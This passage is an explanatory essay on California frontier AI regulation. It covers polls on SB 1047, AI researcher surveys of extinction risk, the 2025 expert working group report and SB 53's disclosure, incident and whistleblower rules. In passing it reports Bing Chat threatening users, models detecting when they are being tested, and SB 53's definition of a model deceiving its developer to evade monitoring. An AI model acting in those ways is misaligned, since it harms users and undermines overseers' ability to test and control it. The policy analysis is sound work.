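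The polls by AIPI and the universities found similar margins of support, although their headline figures differ. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 39 points in July, 37 in AIPI's September poll and 42 in the universities' poll. The universities reported lower support mainly because 28% of their respondents took neither side. AIPI says it uses polls to press lawmakers to act, so the universities' result is a valuable check on AIPI's findings.

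The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came directly from the language of the bill. The question was partly fair, since the bill created a new agency at the time, and Wiener removed the agency three days after the poll closed. But the bill capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the computing cost, so a "small startup" would have had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing for one model to owe tens of millions in fines. Wiener called the question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". The poll was a real survey of 1,005 people, whereas a push poll, strictly speaking, is a campaign message disguised as a survey. It measured how well the opponents' arguments worked on people who had heard nothing else.

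The bill's supporters also overstated what it did. In July, 70% of respondents to AIPI's poll agreed that the state should hold developers liable for catastrophic harms caused by their models. That would be close to strict liability, which SB 1047 did not impose.

Some of the support was weak. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported the bill, 52% thought Newsom should sign it, and only 47% wanted their own representatives to vote for it. The share who were unsure rose from 22% on the first question to 38% on the last. In the September poll with Ball, 62% supported the bill at first. After considering further arguments, only 54% agreed more with its supporters, and after learning which politicians, scientists and newspapers were on each side, 48% did.

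Leaving out a "not sure" answer also raises support. The figure the bill's sponsors publicized most in September was the 80% of American voters who said Newsom should sign, but Economic Security Project Action reported only two answers to that question, "sign it" and "reject it". If AIPI had dropped the undecided respondents from its July poll, its figure for signing would have risen from 52% to 79%.

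### What the polls did in Sacramento

The Chamber got its result into Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes, and the full wording became public only later that day. The legislature passed the bill anyway. Rosenblatt also claimed in his summary that voters felt "great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hurt innovation and jobs, although none of the five questions printed in his memo was about that.

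AIPI claimed even more for its poll of 4–5 August. In AIPI's *Poll*, director Daniel Colson announced an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill as it stood. He said voters rejected Anthropic's requests to scrap the Frontier Model Division and to end liability in cases where no harm had yet occurred. Ten days later, Wiener largely granted both requests. The division had been the least popular of the eight provisions AIPI tested in July, though 53% of respondents still liked it.

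On 18 September, the sponsors issued a press release, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The text correctly reported that 80% wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but the headline presented that figure as support for the bill, which was 78%. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 eleven days later, and his message discussed model size and scientific evidence, not public opinion.

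Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, told KQED in August 2024 that protecting people from AI was "polling at astronomical rates" and that lawmakers would therefore act. She was promoting several AI bills at the time and didn't name a poll. Her remark is good evidence that polling made legislators more comfortable about regulating AI, but it doesn't show that a survey influenced any specific clause.

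Later polls show the same broad support. Carnegie California (2025) surveyed 1,601 adult Californians and found that majorities would put safety ahead of innovation and wanted the government to make AI companies test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm. This is close to what SB 53 requires, but Carnegie published the survey the month after Newsom signed that law. In Massachusetts, most voters would rather their state lead on AI safety than wait for others, according to GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026).

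National polls have also found a good deal of fear about AI. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Legislators can reasonably conclude that voters won't punish them for supporting a safety law. But voters' fear doesn't help legislators decide whether to require annual audits or how many computing operations should make a training run count as frontier, and few voters have reason to hold a view on either.

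### Whom AI Impacts asked

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for the 2016 round, 738 for 2022 and 2,778 for 2023. AI Impacts describes the later 1,580-person round as the largest survey of its time, although its previous round was much larger.

AI Impacts collected the answers for that latest round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the survey in detail. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and removed people it had invited by mistake.

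These respondents know how machine learning works, but most have no special knowledge of biological weapons, power grids or forecasting, which matters just as much for predicting a catastrophe. Researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled. It's hard to say which way this biases the results, because company researchers see the newest models first but also have money and careers tied to those models.

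### One future, two dates

AI Impacts asks researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in the 2022 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the latest one.

These years don't come from a show of hands. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of the participants how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how probable the event was within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves:

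F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to the event happening by year t, F(t) is the average of these probabilities, and the forecast is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers give probabilities of 95%, 45% and 10% for 2047. The average is 50%, so the forecast is 2047, even though two of the three think the event probably won't happen by then. Newspapers therefore misreport the result when they write that "half of researchers expect human-level AI by 2047".

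AI Impacts also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable. In principle this cannot come after high-level machine intelligence, since a machine that can do every task can do every job. Researchers nevertheless put it decades later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the 2023 survey's dates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. In the latest round they were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart.

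The survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expect society to have machines that do everything better and then leave them unused for several generations. A more likely explanation is that the word "occupation" makes people picture real nurses and judges, along with the customs and laws that would keep them employed. The instructions for the question about tasks told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, but some may not have done so.

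A legislator can accurately quote either 2042 or 2098 from the survey, depending on whether they want to act quickly or wait. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore advises against giving a single year. It suggests saying that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, the years by which its combined forecast reaches 20% and 80%. That range is more honest but much less useful for deciding when a law should take effect.

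### What the extinction figure means

The most quoted question, as worded in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), is how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5%. Portfolio reports that in the latest survey the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates; 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

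The survey is only weak evidence that researchers' fears doubled in a year. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump straight from 5% to 10%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of 1,489 respondents answered at least 10%. If about two dozen of those respondents had answered 5% instead, the pooled median would have fallen below 10%. The median answer to one version of the question was already 10% in 2023.

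Journalists have also reported the question as narrower than it was. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* described the 2023 result as the chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". But the researchers had given one figure covering both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and they could have been thinking of a war fought with AI that its owners controlled.

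Language models can also repeat the figure, which makes it look like new evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports an experiment in which researchers asked 241 language models the extinction question. The paper warns that the answers were not independent judgments and probably echoed training data, including published expert polls. A legislative aide who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may therefore get the same survey result again.

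### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

The latest survey had a 10% response rate, so the researchers who answered may differ from those who didn't. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, raised this concern about the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. Researchers who find talk of AI risk silly may not have opened the questionnaire, and they would have given lower numbers. In the most extreme case, if every non-respondent in the latest survey would have put the risk near zero, the share putting it at 10% or more would drop from 51% of respondents to about 5% of everyone invited.

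That extreme is very unlikely. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for participation bias and reported that most groups responded at similar rates. The objection still partly holds, because the check can show whether senior researchers, for example, were less likely to respond, but not what nonrespondents think. It weakens the exact median much more than the broader finding that hundreds of published AI researchers take the danger seriously.

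Critics have also suspected that the extinction figure depends on one unusual question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that everyone who completed the survey answered about such outcomes in two different ways, across four precise questions. The 2023 medians were all 5% or 10%. This is a good reply, and it shows that the extinction estimates are much steadier than the dates for automation, though they may still be wrong.

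The philosopher Émile Torres objected that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record" at predicting breakthroughs, according to Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, which also mentions 2012 research that found experts no more accurate than laypeople in the long term. The forecasts partly support his objection. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved about twelve years earlier. Researchers may have learned something important from ChatGPT, which came out in between, but that would mean their earlier forecast had failed to anticipate it. The researchers who ran the survey conceded that expert predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth" and called them one piece of the puzzle.

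If expert forecasts are poor, though, the reassuring ones are poor too, so a legislator who rejects the 10% estimate has no better source for an estimate of 0%.

### Forecasts that somebody can check

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel that answers new questions every few months. It includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people whose earlier forecasts were unusually accurate. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100.

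FRI's target excludes jobs that are mainly physical, which should make it easier to reach than a machine that does every task. Yet its experts gave a later year than the 2042 in the AI Impacts survey. Part of the reason may be that FRI's AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile. The two groups also contain different people. A careful witness would mention these differences before comparing the dates.

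The panel's short-range questions are more useful because the forecasts can soon be checked against results. FRI asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened in April. Experts expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037. Within a few years, legislators will know which group to trust on such questions about software.

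Newsom asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" in his veto of SB 1047. A series of forecasts with published scores would come closer to that than a median probability of extinction does, but it would still fall short because success at programming tasks does not measure catastrophic risk.

Even a standing panel's results can be reported in ways that others dispute. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, says the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A commenter who checked the full report argued that the summary had misdescribed the answers to this question.

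### Do experts support particular measures?

In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a three-round study of 272 experts, held in late 2025. For 18 of 24 AI risks, the experts judged a catastrophe by 2030 to be more than 10% likely if business continued as usual. When they assumed "pragmatic mitigations", only five risks remained above that level. The state laws cover two of these, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. They don't address the other three, which are environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

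The drop from 18 risks to five suggests that the experts expect precautions to help a lot. But the study counts a financial loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe, so a risk such as unemployment could qualify without causing any deaths. The experts also assessed the mitigations as a package, so legislators cannot use the result to choose between, for example, compliance audits and whistleblower protection.

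The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments and regulators. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable. Their views support putting duties on developers, as the state laws do, and contradict the Chamber's argument during the SB 1047 debate that responsibility belonged with the user who intended the harm.

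Surveys about slowing AI down are cruder. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and nearly 40% favored slowing the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) apparently describes the same survey, but reports that more than half favored slowing or stopping. The two figures can both be right if the second includes people who want a complete halt. Even if the 103 researchers were a random sample, the 40% would have a margin of error of nine or ten points. Almost half of the respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, so support for slowing down doesn't imply general pessimism.

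### From a median to a statute

In the synopsis of its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection refers to catastrophic harms that "many experts have warned of" and gives no percentage. The surveys support a claim of about that strength. They show that concern about extreme risks is common among people who build AI, which answers critics who dismiss that concern as science fiction.

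A legislator also needs to know how much of the risk a law would remove. If the probability of disaster is p and the law removes a fraction r of that risk, the probability falls by p × r. With p at 10% and r at 1%, it falls by 0.1 percentage points. If the researchers' estimate is ten times too high and p is only 1%, it falls by 0.01 points. Even that smaller reduction would save 800,000 lives on average if the disaster were the extinction of eight billion people, so the exact median matters less than either side tends to assume.

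The AI Impacts extinction question measures only p, the probability researchers assign to extinction. If a law doesn't change developers' behavior, then r, the reduction in risk from the law, is zero, and the law is useless whether researchers put p at 5% or 50%. The calculation is also dangerous because the stakes are so large that it can seem to justify almost any burden, including a ban on models that would have saved lives in medicine. A small and uncertain probability is a good reason for measures that impose little burden, such as requiring a company to publish its safety framework. To justify forcing a company to withhold a model, legislators should ask for evidence about that model.

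The survey questions don't match the legal definitions. The state laws can apply to a single incident with just over 50 victims, whereas AI Impacts asks what will happen to the whole human species and, in its general question, sets no deadline. A researcher could give extinction a 0% chance and still think an AI-assisted attack on that smaller scale is likely within five years. That opinion would be more relevant to a frontier safety law than the extinction figure.

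## The expert report California commissioned after the veto

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to help California decide what rules it should have instead. The working group they led published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), nearly nine months later, on 17 June 2025. The group advised the state to protect the people who check on AI developers, collect reports of harm, and make developers disclose more, but the report contains no draft bill.

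### From the governor's request to a final report

The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Newsom wanted them to provide the trajectory analysis he had called for in his veto message, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Google, which had criticized SB 1047, welcomed the initiative, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

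The three leaders of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models set out their plan in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). They planned to review existing research, share a draft in early 2025, take comments and finish by summer, and they kept to this schedule. Twenty other people contributed, all from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie, with Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer as lead writers.

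Another 24 experts reviewed the draft. They included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had signed the professors' letter supporting SB 1047, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

The group ran no experiments and took most of its account of AI's abilities and risks from the International AI Safety Report. It noted that developers were using about four times as much training compute each year, and that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The group made no forecast of its own, so it gave Newsom a good summary of the disagreement but little analysis of how AI was likely to develop.

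### What changed between March and June

The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and gave the public three weeks to respond. It received more than 60 submissions, and academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter. As promised, it summarized the comments without naming who sent them, so outsiders cannot trace most of the changes to a particular company or campaigner.

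Some respondents published their comments, which allows a partial check. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, wanted the report to address the First Amendment, because a law that forces companies to publish information compels them to speak (CDT (2025)). The final version discusses this. CDT also asked for ways to encourage developers to give independent testers access before a model's release, but the working group's list of changes doesn't mention that.

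In *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) warned against safe harbors that would limit developers' liability. The expert group then clarified that the safe harbor it had in mind would protect outside researchers, not AI companies. These matches suggest influence but don't prove it, since others may have made the same points privately.

The group also added new evidence of danger. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a question-and-answer test, and Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Other researchers had found that models can often detect when they are being tested, so tests may understate the risk. Although a high score on virology questions does not show that a novice could make a virus, the findings gave legislators more specific evidence than the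 professors' letters on SB 1047 had.

### Disclosure and outside checks

The group called its approach "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state should draw on what they know and have an independent party check it.

The report recommended more disclosure on five subjects: how developers get their training data, how they manage risks, how they protect model weights from theft, how they test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. To show the need, the group cited the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on how much they publish. In 2024 the average scores were 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures to reduce them and 15% for the effects of models in use. A developer that publishes little may still be careful. Bommasani and Percy Liang, a senior adviser to the group, helped create the index.

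Disclosure can expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, but the group thought the AI industry was so secretive that companies could publish much more before facing a serious trade-off. Companies already produce most of the information for their own use, and their competitors know some of it. The group noted that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The most important disclosure for a frontier safety law is a company's opinion of whether its model could cause a catastrophe, which fits that description less well than a list of data sources does.

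The group distinguished independent researchers who test models from contractors whom the developer pays to test them. Independent researchers are more numerous and more varied, and have no client to please. But many companies' terms of service forbid safety research, and a researcher who finds a flaw may lose access to the model or face legal action. The group therefore favored a safe harbor for good-faith testers, which more than 350 researchers and advocates had requested in an open letter in March 2024. It also wanted a way to share testers' findings, because a method that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models.

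The report did not specify how often outside assessments should happen or who should pay for them. Several commenters pointed out that the field still lacked agreed standards, which makes it risky for legislators to require a favorable assessment before release.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Many existing whistleblower laws protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law. The group saw a gap, because a developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. It suggested that lawmakers consider also protecting good-faith reports of risk, and perhaps covering contractors. It deliberately did not address enforcement or nondisclosure agreements. Leaving out the latter is unfortunate, because they are an obvious way to keep employees quiet.

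The group also proposed a government system for reporting incidents, modeled on the systems for aviation accidents and vaccine side effects. Developers would have to report certain harms, and users could report them voluntarily. Officials would begin with a short list of reportable harms, so that they didn't miss serious reports among trivial ones, and expand it as they learned more.

Experience with reporting in other fields is mixed. The group cited evidence that many people fail to report vaccine reactions even where the law requires it. It also said that a federal system for reporting cyberattacks would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though the group expected the benefits to be far larger.

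The group suggested that a developer might earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by doing enough testing before release and publishing a summary. This would work against the purpose of the reporting system, because reports are most useful for finding harms that testers missed, and the state would lose information about those harms.

### Thresholds that fit a law's purpose

The group advised legislators to decide what a law is for and then choose a threshold to match. It described four kinds:

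| What the threshold measures | Possible use for AI | Comparable rule elsewhere | When the figure is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Number of employees | US workplaces with up to 10 employees are exempt from some injury records | At any time |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | US factories need a permit above a set tonnage of pollution | Before training |
| The model's abilities | Score on a test of finding software flaws | US limit on lead in children's products | After training |
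| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for platforms with 45 million users | After release |

Legislators can exempt small companies if they want to spare start-ups. Test results are a better basis for deciding which developers to cover if the aim is to stop misuse. But a developer that learns it is covered only after releasing a model can't go back and handle its training data more carefully, so the timing limits what a law can require.

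The group warned against using ordinary measures of company size, because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build a very influential model, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. The later state laws nevertheless use revenue to decide who has the heavier duties. The group agreed with Heim and Koessler that compute works best as a first filter. It considered test results and impact more promising, but acknowledged that nobody had settled which tests to trust. It also wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the measure, not just update the threshold.

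### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

AI has nothing like the controlled trials that guide medicine, so the group turned to history for evidence. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful but publicly encouraged doubt. In 1966, the first federal rule required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. The energy industry behaved similarly. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to warming and melting ice caps, but in 1980 the institute published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuel use. The group concluded that governments need access to companies' research on risks and need independent experts to check it.

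The group drew a different lesson from the internet, which was that governments should act early, before unsafe choices become too hard to undo. The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988, a graduate student's runaway program infected 5% to 10% of all connected computers within a day, yet many of the weaknesses remained because so much already depended on the original design.

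Some commenters thought the comparison with tobacco and oil was unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily, though the group had said it was not accusing them of the same motives. A more serious problem is that the danger was real in all six of the group's cases, including the three short success stories it added on pesticides, building codes and seat belts. It included no case of a government that acted early against a danger that never appeared. The history is good evidence that secrecy can be harmful, but legislators can't learn from it how often early regulation is a mistake.

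### What the group did not recommend

The group took no position on any bill and left out AI's effects on jobs and the environment. Jackson (2025) pointed out in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that the group also did not mention a "kill switch".

The report's most important omission was liability. A critic in the online magazine Tech Policy Press complained that it had no substantive discussion of the subject. The group described lawsuits as a slow and piecemeal way to deal with new technology, and suggested that developers with well-documented safety practices might be sued less often. But it never said whether a developer should compensate the victims of a catastrophe, or whether the victims should have to prove negligence.

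The final report mentions incentives for insurance but does not recommend clear liability rules. This is strange given the group's own account of tobacco. Litigation exposed the tobacco companies' research, and a 1998 settlement cost them at least $200 billion over the next 25 years. Arnold and colleagues had argued in April that liability was well suited to uncertain conditions. They also thought insurance could supplement clear liability rules but not replace them.

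The critic in Tech Policy Press also compared commissioning the report to the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies, and noted that the report arrived more than halfway through the 2025 legislative session. The veto set supporters of regulation back a year, but the report itself probably caused little delay, since Wiener introduced SB 53 in January without waiting for it.

### How much evidence should a law need?

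When Newsom insisted on evidence in his veto message, AI researchers were already divided over how much evidence regulation required. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from people who wanted regulation to wait for better evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues had told Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted new rules only once researchers understood AI's marginal risk compared with existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including Bommasani and Li, argued in a 2024 article that "highly committal" policies required a high standard of evidence.

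This caution is sensible because a strict rule imposes burdens as soon as it takes effect, while its benefits depend on preventing a disaster that might never have happened. Without a way to measure the risk, nobody can tell whether the rule has reduced it.

Casper and colleagues answered that a high bar for evidence can prevent that evidence from appearing. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, but Microsoft never published a report that would have let other researchers learn from the failure. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, because the documents could be used against the companies in court. A long run without accidents can also mislead people, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth.

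They also argued that industry shapes the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Most academic computer scientists have taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. This gives companies plenty of opportunity to influence which questions researchers ask, though it doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong.

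Casper and colleagues' main proposal depends on the difference between substantive rules and process rules. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do with a model, for example by banning its release. A process rule governs how the developer works, for example by requiring it to record its tests. They accepted that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they thought it was a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They listed 15 process rules, including registration of models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

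Casper and colleagues called the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", but people who want a higher standard can reasonably reply that outside assessments and incident systems cost far more than filling in a form, as the federal estimate for cyberattack reports shows. Badly designed disclosure rules can also do harm. CDT, which supports transparency rules, warned that vague ones lead to token disclosures and use up political will that could have gone to better proposals. The California group also learned from the internet that early technical choices are hard to undo, and the same argument applies to early laws.

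The two camps are closer than their language suggests. Bommasani, Li and others had called for incident reporting and testing in their 2024 article, although Casper and colleagues complained that the article gave regulators no particular role. The California group then cited Casper and colleagues in support of rules that generate evidence. It also rejected the idea that lawmakers must wait for observed harm, arguing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do extensive damage.

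The disagreement is about rules like those in SB 1047. The bill's requirements to publish protocols and undergo audits were process rules, which Casper and colleagues would have wanted early. Its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was a substantive rule, and by their reasoning, weak evidence could be a legitimate reason to postpone it. A legislator could therefore have accepted most of what they wrote and still voted against the bill.

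### The authors' other interests

Newsom gave the job to Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reported her opposition when he announced her role. Future rules might also affect her start-up, World Labs.

The California report lists Li only as a member of Stanford University, and its list of contributors doesn't mention World Labs. It states that affiliations are "for identification purposes only" and that the work does not represent the contributors' institutions. Casper and colleagues had already criticized the 2024 article for not disclosing five authors' company ties. Three of the five also worked on the California report: Li as a leader, Liang as a senior adviser and the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica as a reviewer. The group did disclose, in a footnote, that some of its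 members had also written the federal advisory committee's recommendation on which it based its case for incident reporting.

These ties don't explain the report very well. A group trying to protect AI companies is unlikely to have recommended that they publish more about their risks and face independent testing, or to have compared their situation with the tobacco industry's. The report's omission of liability fits Li's earlier objection that SB 1047 would punish developers for other people's misuse. But there is no evidence that she kept the subject out, and the group may have avoided it because it was the most divisive part of a bill the governor had just vetoed.

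## SB 53: California's disclosure law

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish, but it doesn't set a level of safety they must reach. When Governor Newsom signed the law, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

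### Two tiers of developers

Under the enacted text, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue has only the lighter duties.

Developers in the lower tier must report critical safety incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model, but theirs only has to give a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use.

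SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for doing so. The attorney general might still be able to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general.

The definition of catastrophic risk requires that the deaths or damage come from a single incident, so a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each would probably not count, although they total $2 billion. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Legislators also excluded lawful activity by the federal government, and information available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

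### What large developers must publish

A large developer's frontier AI framework must cover ten topics. The central ones concern the decision to use a model: how the company defines dangerous levels of capability, how it tests for them, what precautions it then applies, and how it reviews those precautions before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also explain how the company:

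- draws on national and international standards;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased model weights;
- responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure that its staff follow the framework;
- decides when to update the framework;
- manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the change can take effect before the public learns of it.

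A large developer's transparency reports must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep an unredacted version for five years.

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months by default, though the developer may propose another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from public records requests. They are the state's main regular source of information about models that a developer uses but hasn't released.

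### Incident reports and whistleblowers

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

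Developers must report to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering an incident, and to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report only has to give the incident's date, why it qualifies, a brief description, and whether internal use was involved. The public can also send reports, which Cal OES may review but doesn't have to.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The rules don't protect leaks to journalists. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence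 that it would have acted the same way without the report. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations.

### How closely legislators followed the expert report

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and quoted the report beside most of the main provisions. Some provisions match the report more closely than others.

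| Working group's advice | SB 53 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose risk management, security of weights and testing | Frameworks and transparency reports | Followed |
| Disclose how developers get training data and how people use models | Intended uses only; an earlier state law covers some training data | Mostly left out |
| Give government access to companies' own research on risks | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Followed in part |
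| Encourage independent testing and protect good-faith researchers | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | Weakened; legal protection left out |
| Consider protecting good-faith reports of risk, perhaps including contractors' | Protection for certain employees who report a substantial danger | Weakened |
| Combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Both, through Cal OES | Followed |
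| Avoid ordinary measures of company size | Revenue test for the heavier duties | Rejected |
| Be ready to replace the threshold's measure, not just its number | The Department of Technology recommends changes every year; only the legislature can make them | Followed in part |

Legislators went further than the working group, which had deliberately not addressed nondisclosure agreements. SB 53 forbids any contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Legislators also ignored the group's suggestion that developers who test their models well might be exempted from incident reporting.

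The dates help show which parts of SB 53 the report could have inspired. When the Senate passed the bill in May, it covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Wiener added the disclosure rules in July, after the final report came out, and kept the existing whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The idea for those protections therefore cannot have come from the report, although the staff quoted it beside that section. Wiener had included similar protections in SB 1047, along with safety protocols and incident reports. The report's clearest contribution is the two-part reporting system, which the staff said came from its recommendation. The report may have mattered even more by giving Newsom a reason to sign a bill containing ideas he had rejected a year earlier.

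### What the September amendments removed

On 16 July 2025, the Assembly committee approved SB 53 after adding mandatory third-party audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The audits would have begun in 2030, but they were removed by early September. The staff listed their removal first among the changes made to meet the opposition's concerns, and acknowledged that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

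Other changes reduced what the state and the public would learn. Legislators required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they caused harm, and made risk assessments for internally used models confidential. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors, including the outside testers companies hire to look for dangers.

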